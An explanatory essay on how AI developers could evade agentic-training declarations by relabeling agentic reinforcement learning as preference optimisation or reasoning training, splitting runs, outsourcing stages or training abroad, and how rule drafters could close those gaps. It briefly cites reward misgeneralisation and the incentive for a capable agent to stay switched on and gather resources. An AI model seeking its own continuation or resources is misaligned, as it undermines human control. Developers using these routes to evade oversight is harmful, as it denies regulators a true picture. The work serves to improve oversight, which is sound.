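# Evading AI training declarations by splitting, outsourcing and relabeling agentic training

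## What is a training declaration, and how can a true one be incomplete?

A training declaration is a formal statement in which an AI developer tells a regulator or inspector how it trained a model. It might list the stages of training, the methods and data used in each, and the amount of computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Declarations matter to some proposals that developers should build AI as a tool and not build autonomous general agents, which are systems that pursue goals across many kinds of task with little supervision. Checking whether a developer has kept to that limit requires some knowledge of how it made the model.

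A developer can defeat the check by lying. It can also defeat the check, on purpose or by accident, with a declaration that contains only true statements but omits the training that made the model an agent.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Developers usually train a model in the order of stages below, although they may skip, repeat or combine stages.

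In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in very large collections of text, much of it from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred recent works, describes this as behavior cloning, in which the model learns to continue a text as its human authors would have. The model picks up language and a great deal of knowledge, but it does not learn to consistently answer the person who writes to it.

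Mid-training is a newer, looser term. It usually means further training on the same kind of prediction, using a smaller and better selected body of text, such as mathematics, computer code or long documents. This shifts what the model is good at and prepares it for later stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write examples of requests and good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. This turns a program that continues text into one that responds to instructions. Good examples are hard to obtain in quantity, as Zhang and colleagues note. This is one reason developers turned to methods that score the model's output and don't need an example answer for it to copy.

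Preference optimization is the oldest of these methods in common use. People or another AI model compare two or more outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers train a separate model to predict these preferences, then use its predictions as a reward. Others adjust the weights directly from the comparisons. Both approaches mainly change the model's manner and judgment, including how helpful its answers are, what tone they take, and which requests it refuses.

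In reasoning reinforcement learning, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as a sum or a programming exercise, and receives a reward when its answer is right. It usually answers in one long response. Over many attempts, it learns to work through intermediate steps and revisit its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of model widely known.

Agentic reinforcement learning also uses rewards, but the developer places the model in an environment, a software world with its own tools and scoring. The model takes a step, sees the result and chooses the next step, whereas in preference optimization the exercise ends once the model has responded. For example, it might open the files of a faulty program, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try again. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The reward may come only at the end, when the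 tests pass, or partly along the way. This training teaches the model to plan, use tools, keep track of what it has done and recover from failures over many steps.

Everything after pre-training and mid-training is often lumped together as post-training, though some writers count mid-training in it as well.

### Why some want agentic training declared

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for building powerful AI without agency. It divides agency into three components: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (the tendency to prefer one outcome in the world to another and to act accordingly). The paper argues that a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would remove most of that danger. Its proposed alternative,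 Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and very limited affordances. One part of it proposes theories that would explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* similarly argues for tools and against autonomous general agents.

Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that earns the most reward over time, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this search can go wrong. The reward may fail to capture what the developer wanted, or the reward may be right but the model learns something that only coincided with it during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the end. The same kind of error could be serious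 in a capable general agent, because staying switched on and gaining control of resources are useful for almost any goal, including a mistaken one.

A natural next step would be to ask developers how much of this training they have done, but the paper does not propose this. It is a research plan, and on law it says only that technical solutions also need legislation, regulation and treaties. Part of its argument is even a reason not to watch the last stage alone. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained purely to predict human text has no goals of its own, but that instruction tuning and preference training, which both come before any agentic stage, typically give it some. They add that a user can turn a model with no agentic training into an agent by wrapping it in software that states a goal, carries out the model's suggestions and feeds back the results.

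The better reason for singling out agentic training is that it makes a model competent at pursuing goals. Zhang and colleagues call reinforcement learning the critical mechanism that turns planning, tool use and memory from fixed add-ons into flexible behavior. A wrapped model may well have a goal but be poor at reaching it, and a developer makes it better through long, rewarded practice at multi-step tasks. A declaration of that practice would therefore be strong evidence that a model is an agent, but the lack of a declaration would be much weaker evidence that the model is a tool.

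Testing the finished model helps an inspector but can't replace knowing its training history, because tests cover only the situations that the testers think of. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in circumstances that differ from its training. Knowing what the model practiced at least helps testers decide what to test.

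### Two statutes and a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force, require some disclosure about models and have rules for counting the computation that went into them. Neither requires developers to declare agentic training as such. Most of the legal wording available for testing a declaration rule comes from these two laws and a draft treaty.

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, since August 2, 2025. A provider, the company that puts such a model on the European market, must generally keep technical documentation of the training and testing process and give it to the authorities on request. If the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also notify the European Commission, stating the amount and how it was estimated. The Commission's *Guidelines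 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from August 2, 2026. The passage most relevant to agentic training concerns providers who notify the Commission of a model but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises them to include any information that bears on capability, such as training techniques and expected tool use, but this advice does not extend to providers who seek no exemption.

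SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The required contents do not include the training method. The statute's definition of a covered model mentions reinforcement learning, but only as computation to include in the total. An earlier California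 bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 53 concentrates instead on the moment of deployment.

The draft treaty goes much further. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would be the first members, and other states would join them. No state has adopted it, and its drafters concede that the political will is missing. Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it before it starts and submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to verify that the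 code used only techniques on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares parts of this system to nuclear arms control. Of the three texts, the draft comes closest to requiring a full training declaration, but it too has no separate category for agentic training. It defines a "training run" as any process that optimizes a model's weights by learning or search.

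### The running example

None of these texts contains the rule that the tool-not-agent proposals would need, so this section uses an invented rule and a fictional developer. The developer trains a single model in four stages. For simplicity, the example omits mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.

| Stage | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Preference optimization | 2 × 10²² |
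| Reasoning reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²³ |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The invented rule is short: a developer must declare any agentic reinforcement learning run above 10²³ FLOP.

The overall scale is realistic. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two well-known 2025 models. The division among the later stages is made up. The example could not arise under MIRI's draft, which forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the pre-training run alone is larger than that.

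### False declarations and incomplete ones

Suppose the developer declares its agentic run but falsely reports it as 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector with access to the data center's logs can compare them with the declared figure and find the discrepancy.

Suppose the declaration describes only the first three stages, with the correct figure for each. The logs for those stages will match every statement in it, but the agentic run is missing, so the inspector has no entry for that run to check. This declaration is incomplete, meaning that its statements are all true but it omits training that the rule was meant to reveal. To find the gap, the inspector has to suspect that other training took place.

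An incomplete declaration need not be dishonest. The developer may have hidden a run that the rule plainly covered, or it may have read the rule carefully and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the run fell outside it. Better inspection helps with hidden runs, but if the developer has read the rule correctly, only better drafting of the rule helps. After accepting a provider's case for exemption, the European Commission may reverse its decision if the information behind it proves "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading", so substantial incompleteness is sufficient grounds by itself. SB 53 prohibits certain "materially false or misleading" statements but does not mention incomplete ones. Whether an omission is a breach therefore depends a good deal on the rule's wording.

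For the invented rule to cover the run of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, its drafters would have to settle what a stage is called, how runs are added up, when the duty ends, who counts as the developer, and where the rule applies.

The name comes first because the invented rule depends on the word "agentic", and the developer chooses what to call its own work. Checking the label against the research literature will not always expose a misleading one. Zhang and colleagues separate preference-based training from agentic training, but their preference-based category also includes rewards from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which others would call reasoning reinforcement learning. A developer could take a label from a respected survey and mislead an inspector who uses the same word more narrowly.

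The rule applies to a "run", so if a developer does its agentic training in several sessions, with pauses and changes of task between them, someone has to decide whether to add them up as one run or treat them as many. SB 53 and the AI Act avoid part of this difficulty by counting a model's computation across all its training stages.

A developer can also keep training a model after filing its declaration. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The European Commission treats any further development by the provider, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep the documentation up to date. The invented rule gives no date, so a developer could reasonably think the duty ends with certification, the official acceptance of a model based on its declaration and tests.

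The rule also doesn't define "developer". The company that pre-trained the model may hire a contractor for the agentic stage, or release the weights and leave that stage to a downstream modifier, an unrelated company that trains the model further. Each company could then make a true declaration that covers only its own training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and markets it is the provider, which settles the contractor case.

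A true declaration can also omit training done abroad. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are established. But MIRI's draft makes each member state responsible only for its own training runs and those of entities within its jurisdiction, so a declaration may leave out a run by a foreign affiliate in a country that has not joined.

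## Where does preference optimization end and agentic reinforcement learning begin?

In the running example, the developer could truthfully list its fourth stage, the agentic run of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, as "preference optimization." A single run can be both, because researchers use "preference optimization" for a way of calculating how to change a model's weights, whereas "agentic" describes the tasks on which the model practices.

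### One step or many

Zhang and colleagues distinguish preference optimization from agentic reinforcement learning using the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decision-making. It specifies the states a decision-maker can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards it receives. It also includes a horizon T, which is the number of decisions in one episode, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

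Preference-based training is then a degenerate case with T = 1 and γ = 1: one fully visible prompt and one scored response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of such training in this form:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt from a dataset, y is the response, and r(x, y) is its reward. The model in training, π, gives each possible response a probability π(y|x), and E is the average over prompts and π's responses. The reference model π₀ is usually the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

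Zhang and colleagues model agentic reinforcement learning as a partially observable Markov decision process with T greater than 1. "Partially observable" means that the model never sees the full state of its environment, only an observation of it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. The observation is the current web page together with the instruction. The model reads everything it has seen and done so far and outputs an action, such as a search or a click on the "buy" button, and the environment returns the next page and a reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) states the goal as:

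maximize J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The reward at step t is rₜ, and the sum Σ runs over all the steps of the episode. The factor γᵗ is the product of t copies of γ, so later rewards count for less. J(π) is the model's resulting score, and E is now an average over whole trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions produced as the model and the environment respond to each other. Developers often subtract a KL term here as well. When T = 1, the sum contains a single reward and the formula reduces to the first goal. The two goals therefore belong to one family of problems that differ in the number of steps, and a legal definition has to specify what counts as a step.

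A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token counted as a step, an ordinary chat answer would have hundreds of steps, and almost all reward training would be agentic. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, avoids this by treating the whole output of one call to the model as one action. But an episode with many tool calls may still have few steps, because one piece of code can call several tools. *ProgAgent* (2026) trains models to call tools by writing code, and divides actions into natural-language responses and tool actions, which may change the state of the environment.

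Given these choices, a declaration rule could define agentic reinforcement learning as training by reward on episodes in which the model is called more than once, can act on an environment, and receives an observation between actions.

### DPO and GRPO

That definition does not refer to any algorithm, but a developer filling in a form would probably name one of the two that appear most often in the papers discussed here.

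Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Its data consist of prompts, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and training minimizes this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model, relative to the reference model, makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable.

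No reward appears in the formula, but one is hidden there. For any given reward, the one-step goal above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each probability π₀(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by a number Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this equation around gives the reward in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption that the probability of someone preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. Fitting the language model to the comparisons is therefore the same as fitting a reward function and then finding the best language model for it, but takes one calculation instead of two.

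Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it uses rewards directly to make good outputs more probable. The model produces a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and a scoring system gives each output a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

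The algorithm raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. For example, if one attempt in a group of four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm removes the incentive to change an output's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, and a KL term again keeps the model close to a reference model.

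Preference optimization learns from comparisons and agentic reinforcement learning learns from rewards, but they differ less than their names suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers a group of two outputs, one right and one wrong. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so GRPO pushes the better output up and the worse one down, much as DPO does. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards as a contrast between every correct output and every incorrect one. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for whole trajectories. If rewards are right-or-wrong and the cut-off is left out, GRPO and DPO push each pair in the same direction and differ only in how strongly. The proof assumes that both train on the same trajectories. In practice they often do not, and that can matter more than the choice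 of formula.

### A loss that fits any task

In the DPO formula, y can be any output to which the model assigns a probability. Truong and colleagues use a whole trajectory as y, so training compares a successful sequence of tool calls with a failed one. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions and of the environment's replies. The replies' probabilities do not depend on the model's weights, so they cancel when DPO divides π by π₀, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the model's actions.

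*ToolBrain* (2025), a training framework for tool-using agents, offers DPO and GRPO as alternatives. For DPO, the software runs the agent several times on the same request, calculates a reward for each run, picks a preferred and a rejected response, and applies the DPO loss. DPO can use the same runs and reward function as GRPO.

GRPO can also be used without an agent. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, without tools, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. By the definition above, this is one-step training with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

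Experts disagree on whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning (RL). Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", but *ToolBrain* lists it as an RL algorithm, and *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used offline RL method. Both a developer who declares "no reinforcement learning" after a DPO run and an inspector who disputes that declaration can therefore cite a respectable source.

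### Offline, semi-online and online

"Offline" in that description refers to where the training examples come from. In offline training, a fixed model, often the one from the previous stage, produces all the outputs before the run begins. In online training, the current model produces new outputs for each update, so it learns from its own latest mistakes. Semi-online training lies between the two, with the developer replacing the generating model with the current one every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline if the developer never replaces the generating model.

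Both DPO and GRPO can be run offline or online, though people often think of DPO as offline and GRPO as online because each began that way. *Humanline* (2025) notes that PPO, the older policy-gradient method that GRPO is derived from, performs about as well as offline DPO if its training data stay fixed.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares methods along this range. It tests offline, semi-online and online DPO, as well as GRPO, on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on open-ended chat requests, where GPT-4o judged the results. Every method improved on the starting model. Semi-online and online DPO did significantly better than offline DPO on both kinds of task, and online DPO did slightly better than GRPO. For the chat requests, the researchers tested shorter refresh intervals, s = 5 and s = 10, because 32 updates were already a full pass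 through the data and s = 100 was too unstable with the training settings used there.

In these results, the freshness of the data mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The tasks called for single responses, so the results do not settle how the methods compare on tool use, but they remove one reason for treating a preference loss as weaker or more benign. Developers also have a practical reason to choose the middle of the range. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins because the method separates generating and scoring from updating the weights, so each can run in large batches. Its "preferences" come from programs that predict a protein's properties, not from human judgments of style or helpfulness.

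### Preference training on whole agent trajectories

Zhou and colleagues used offline DPO to train a research agent, a model that answers hard questions by searching the web over many steps. Their training questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained it to imitate 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. This model made several attempts at each task, another language model scored them, and the team paired the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs in total.

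DPO raised the score on all six benchmarks. The score rose from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require several steps and tools, and from 24.2 to 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The gains were modest because the model already had most of its ability after imitation training. The final model roughly matched some larger agents trained with online reinforcement learning, but WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained model of the same size, scored 31.8 on the Chinese BrowseComp. Much of DPO's appeal is its lower cost. When the team tried GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

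At the other end of the range, Truong and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights and five tools. The model makes four fresh attempts at each task. Each attempt earns points for a correct answer and loses a few for extra tool calls and steps. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the preferred trajectory and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Without training, the system scored 17.2% on GAIA. Comparing whole trajectories with DPO raised the score only to 21.3%, while Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents, reached 33.1%. Comparing outcomes gives every action in a trajectory the same credit or blame, even if a single bad search caused the failure. Also comparing matching steps within the two trajectories raised the score to 36.2%, and giving more weight to the hard comparisons raised it to 41.7%.

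This training meets every part of the definition of agentic reinforcement learning, because the model acts over several steps, calls tools, sees results, and improves according to a score. Yet a developer could enter it on a form under its full name, Fair Multi-Level Preference Optimization, which mentions neither agents nor reinforcement learning.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment, which used just 161 preference pairs, built by finding the points at which successful and failed attempts diverged. The average reward on 375 customer-service tasks was 0.304 at first, 0.338 with software that guides the choice of tools, and 0.355 after DPO. The training accounts for only 0.017 of the 0.051 improvement, and most of that gain came in two of the test's areas, airlines and retail.

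### The same task, trained twice

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) directly compares the two methods on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same recordings of expert behavior for both. The task is the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools while dealing with a simulated customer over a long exchange.

The preference version first trains the model to imitate the recordings. Then, at each recorded step, the current model proposes four next actions. The algorithm discards any that match the expert's choice and keeps the remaining one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This becomes the rejected action and the expert's becomes the preferred one. A DPO loss, together with a continued imitation term, updates the weights. The algorithm refreshes the rejected actions from the current model in five rounds. The proposed actions are never carried out, so no customer replies and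 no tool runs during training.

In the GRPO version, the model holds whole conversations with the simulated customer, and the algorithm updates the model's weights based on how those conversations turn out.

| Training | Success on τ-bench retail | Time per update (imitation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | – |
| Imitation | 21.7% | 1 |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% | 1.6 |
| GRPO | 40.0% | 13.6 |

The results of the last two overlap within their margins of error. The first developer would write "DPO" on a form with one box for the algorithm, and the second would write "GRPO". An inspector would probably classify the first as preference optimization, alongside training for tone and politeness, and the second as reinforcement learning. The invented rule would then apply to at most the second model, although both serve the simulated customer about equally well.

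A GRPO update takes 8.5 times as long as an Agentic-DPO update, so switching to Agentic-DPO could also bring a run below the rule's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, whatever the developer calls the training. If computation fell in the same proportion and the number of updates stayed the same, neither of which is certain, the running example's 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would become about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The method trains the model only at states that appear in the expert recordings, so it cannot cover new situations that the model's own behavior would lead to. Chen and Yuille expect online training to help with tasks that need much exploration. In the same comparison, preference training on whole trajectories did poorly, averaging 20.9%, and its results varied widely between runs.

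### Questions that separate the cases

An inspector could sort most of these cases by asking what happened in a training episode and where its data came from. The table also lists *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which in one stage applies GRPO to an agent's actions but treats each action as a separate one-step decision.

| Work | Algorithm | One training example | Source of the data |
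|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | GRPO | One written solution, no tools | Current model |
| Truong and colleagues | Form of DPO | Up to three turns with tools | Current model |
| Zhou and colleagues | DPO | Whole trajectory with tools | Earlier version of the model |
| Chen and Yuille | DPO | One action, not carried out | Expert recordings and current model |
| *Cross-Level Agentic Actions* | GRPO | One agent action | Dataset and current model |

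A question about steps should cover how many times the model was called in one episode and whether it received a result between calls. This distinguishes *DeepSeekMath* from the work of Truong and colleagues, though the algorithms used in the two papers would suggest the opposite order. A separate question about tools should cover which tools the model could use and whether its actions took effect, because one step may contain many tool calls.

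The source of the data matters most for offline training. In Zhou et al., the agent had finished all its searches before the DPO run began, so a developer could truthfully describe that run alone as training on a fixed set of text. The form should therefore require developers to state which model produced the data, in what environment, and how often they refreshed it. They should also have to state how the better output was chosen, since "preferred" can mean that a person liked the tone or that a program confirmed the task was done.

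Chen and Yuille's method would still be hard to classify. It falls outside the definition of agentic reinforcement learning because each comparison has one step and nothing happens in an environment, but its examples are excerpts from long episodes and it produces a better agent. The one-step GRPO stage is hard to classify for the same reason. Drafters could cover both by extending the duty to any training on material from multi-step episodes with tools, regardless of the loss used or who generated the episodes.

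That wording would also cover plain imitation, which involves neither rewards nor comparisons. One reason to include imitation is that the agent of Zhou and colleagues scored 47.6 on GAIA after imitation alone, the same as WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning. But imitation doesn't reliably produce a capable agent. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, it lowered the GAIA score from 17.2% to 6.3%. Including imitation would bring in a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning, some of which doesn't make a model a better agent, but excluding it would miss some capable agents.

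## Does reasoning training already produce an agent?

The running example lists reasoning reinforcement learning separately, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the invented rule does not require the developer to declare it. That exemption makes sense only if training on problems the model answers in a single response leaves it well short of being an agent. Software repair is a good test case because developers can pose the same repair as a few separate questions or as one long job for an agent.

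### Kimi-Dev

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software-repair model trained at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and tests it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each report, the model must write a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as correct if the project's tests then pass.

Yang and colleagues trained the model in a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software decides the order of the steps, whereas an agent would choose its own. The software gives the model the bug report and a list of files, and prompts it to pick the files that need changing. It then gives the model those files and prompts it for the edit. Two more prompts have the model write a test that reproduces the bug. The model answers each prompt in one response and a program can check the answer, so the repair becomes a few reasoning problems.

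Training began with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an open model with 72 billion weights. The model was mid-trained on about 150 billion tokens, built largely from GitHub bug reports and code changes, and then trained to imitate long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The last stage was reinforcement learning on only the editing questions. A patch earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. A new test earned 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

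In the evaluation, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug, and the software chose the patch that did best against the tests. This solved 60.4% of the bugs, compared with 48.0% for one patch and one test.

The team then turned the model into an agent by fine-tuning it on 5,016 public recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software over many turns. With one attempt of up to 100 turns per bug, it fixed 48.6% of the bugs, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was not trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning.

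These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 74.9% in 2025. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, says the larger one scored 71.9% as an agent before its full post-training. The same checkpoint solved only 10.4% of DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long tasks.

To find out which stage had helped most, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of their model on increasingly large samples of the recordings: the base model, the mid-trained one, the one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the final one. The final version needed only about 100 recordings to match the base model's performance with all 5,016. In long sessions, the base model gained little after about 50 turns, while the final version still made progress beyond 70. Over three attempts at every bug, the base model's first completed edit was correct 484 times and the final version's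 605 times. Later checking and revision added 94 correct fixes for the base model and 113 for the final version.

Skills learned from single answers therefore transfer to agents, but reinforcement learning may not account for most of that transfer. With 200 recordings or more, the mid-trained version did about as well as the final one. With no recordings, the final version did worse as an agent than the version before reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had become too specialized in the workflow's question format.

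The mid-training data also already contained agent sessions. Yang and colleagues had another model open and search files with imitation tools that could not run code, then added human edits rewritten as tool calls. Training repeated these sessions, about 10 billion tokens, four times, so they made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. The experiment therefore does not cleanly test whether reasoning training alone carries over.

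*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a later study of mid-training for software agents, repeated part of the comparison with better recordings. These were about 18,500 successful sessions by GLM-4.6, a newer model, in real projects. Every model in the table derives from Qwen2.5-72B.

| Training before the recordings | Score after the older recordings | Score after the better recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 38.0% | 56.6% |
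| Kimi-Dev, mid-training | about 46% | – |
| Kimi-Dev, all stages | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| *daVinci-Dev* mid-training on reconstructed human code changes | 46.4% | 58.2% |

With the better recordings, the base model caught up with Kimi-Dev completely. In this case, good agent data could replace the head start that reasoning training gave Kimi-Dev.

### What multi-turn training adds

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) trained an agent directly. The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, largely because it often wrote badly formed commands. Fine-tuning on 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised this to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning on whole sessions, in which the model ran commands and read their output, then raised it to 39.0%. Rewarded practice over many turns can therefore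 nearly double the score of a model that already knows the format. The final score is lower than Kimi-Dev's, but Kimi-Dev had learned from recordings of a stronger model, so the two results don't show which route is better.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the next moves of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the same situations before and after multi-turn training. The trained version made the better move in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game, but just after a mistake it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%. Its overall advantage shrank when it had few turns, and sometimes reversed. The training had mainly taught it to recover from errors and keep going. Kimi-Dev's reasoning training seems to have taught some of the same ability to keep going without any multi-turn reward.

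Engineers at the Russian company Yandex tested reasoning training more directly in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). They first trained a model on difficult reasoning problems without tool use. It did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks after both were given the same fine-tuning for agent tasks. Adding records of tool use greatly narrowed the gap. In a separate comparison, such records also made later reinforcement learning more stable and successful.

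Transfer from agentic training to reasoning is weaker and depends on the method. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and then tested it on mathematics and science questions. Imitation lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 6.91 points. Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning left the original scores roughly unchanged. The paper's own method, which rewards critical reasoning about actions, gave the highest scores of the versions tested. An inspector therefore can't assume that a model with good reasoning scores got them by training on reasoning problems.

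### Interpreters, search and executable tests

A lot of training falls between a single written answer and a software agent's long session. Under the definition in the previous section, training is agentic if the model acts on an environment and receives an observation before it acts again.

A model trained with a code interpreter writes a short program while working on a mathematics problem, reads the output and continues. *RTPO* (2026) treats this as multi-turn agent training, while *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) presents similar training as mathematical reasoning with tools. Both fit the definition, even though the model in *Learning to Use Tools* ended up making only about one working tool call per rollout. "Reasoning training" accurately describes the purpose but omits the tool, so "reasoning training with a code interpreter" would be better. Drafters might reasonably exempt an interpreter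 that has no network access and keeps nothing between problems, since practice with such a limited tool provides little evidence of a model's ability to act in the world.

The number of calls is a poor basis for such an exemption. In the *RTPO* experiments, the untrained model made 17 Python calls on a set of competition problems and solved one problem, while the trained model made four calls and solved ten.

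The label "reasoning" is misleading for training with search, because the model chooses what to look up, reads the results and uses them to plan its next query. Yandex's engineers built training questions that should take at least eight searches each. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, averaged 12 steps on them and got 43% right. The final answer is a single name, which a program can check as easily as the answer to a math problem. A developer could cite that check to call the training "reasoning", even though the model has practiced the work of a research agent.

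A developer can honestly call its training "reasoning training" even when the reward comes from an executable test. Kimi-Dev's reinforcement learning ran code in isolated containers, and Moonshot's system could run more than 10,000 of them at once. The model wrote each patch in one response and never saw the test results, which affected it only through the reward. An inspector who saw only the equipment might still mistake this for agentic training. If the software had returned the error messages and allowed another attempt, the training would have been agentic, with the same containers and tests. An inspector could distinguish the two cases by asking the previous section's question about results between calls.

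Without such questions, the developer in the running example could combine its third and fourth stages and truthfully report 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP of "training on problems with checkable answers."

### Agent data and rewards in earlier stages

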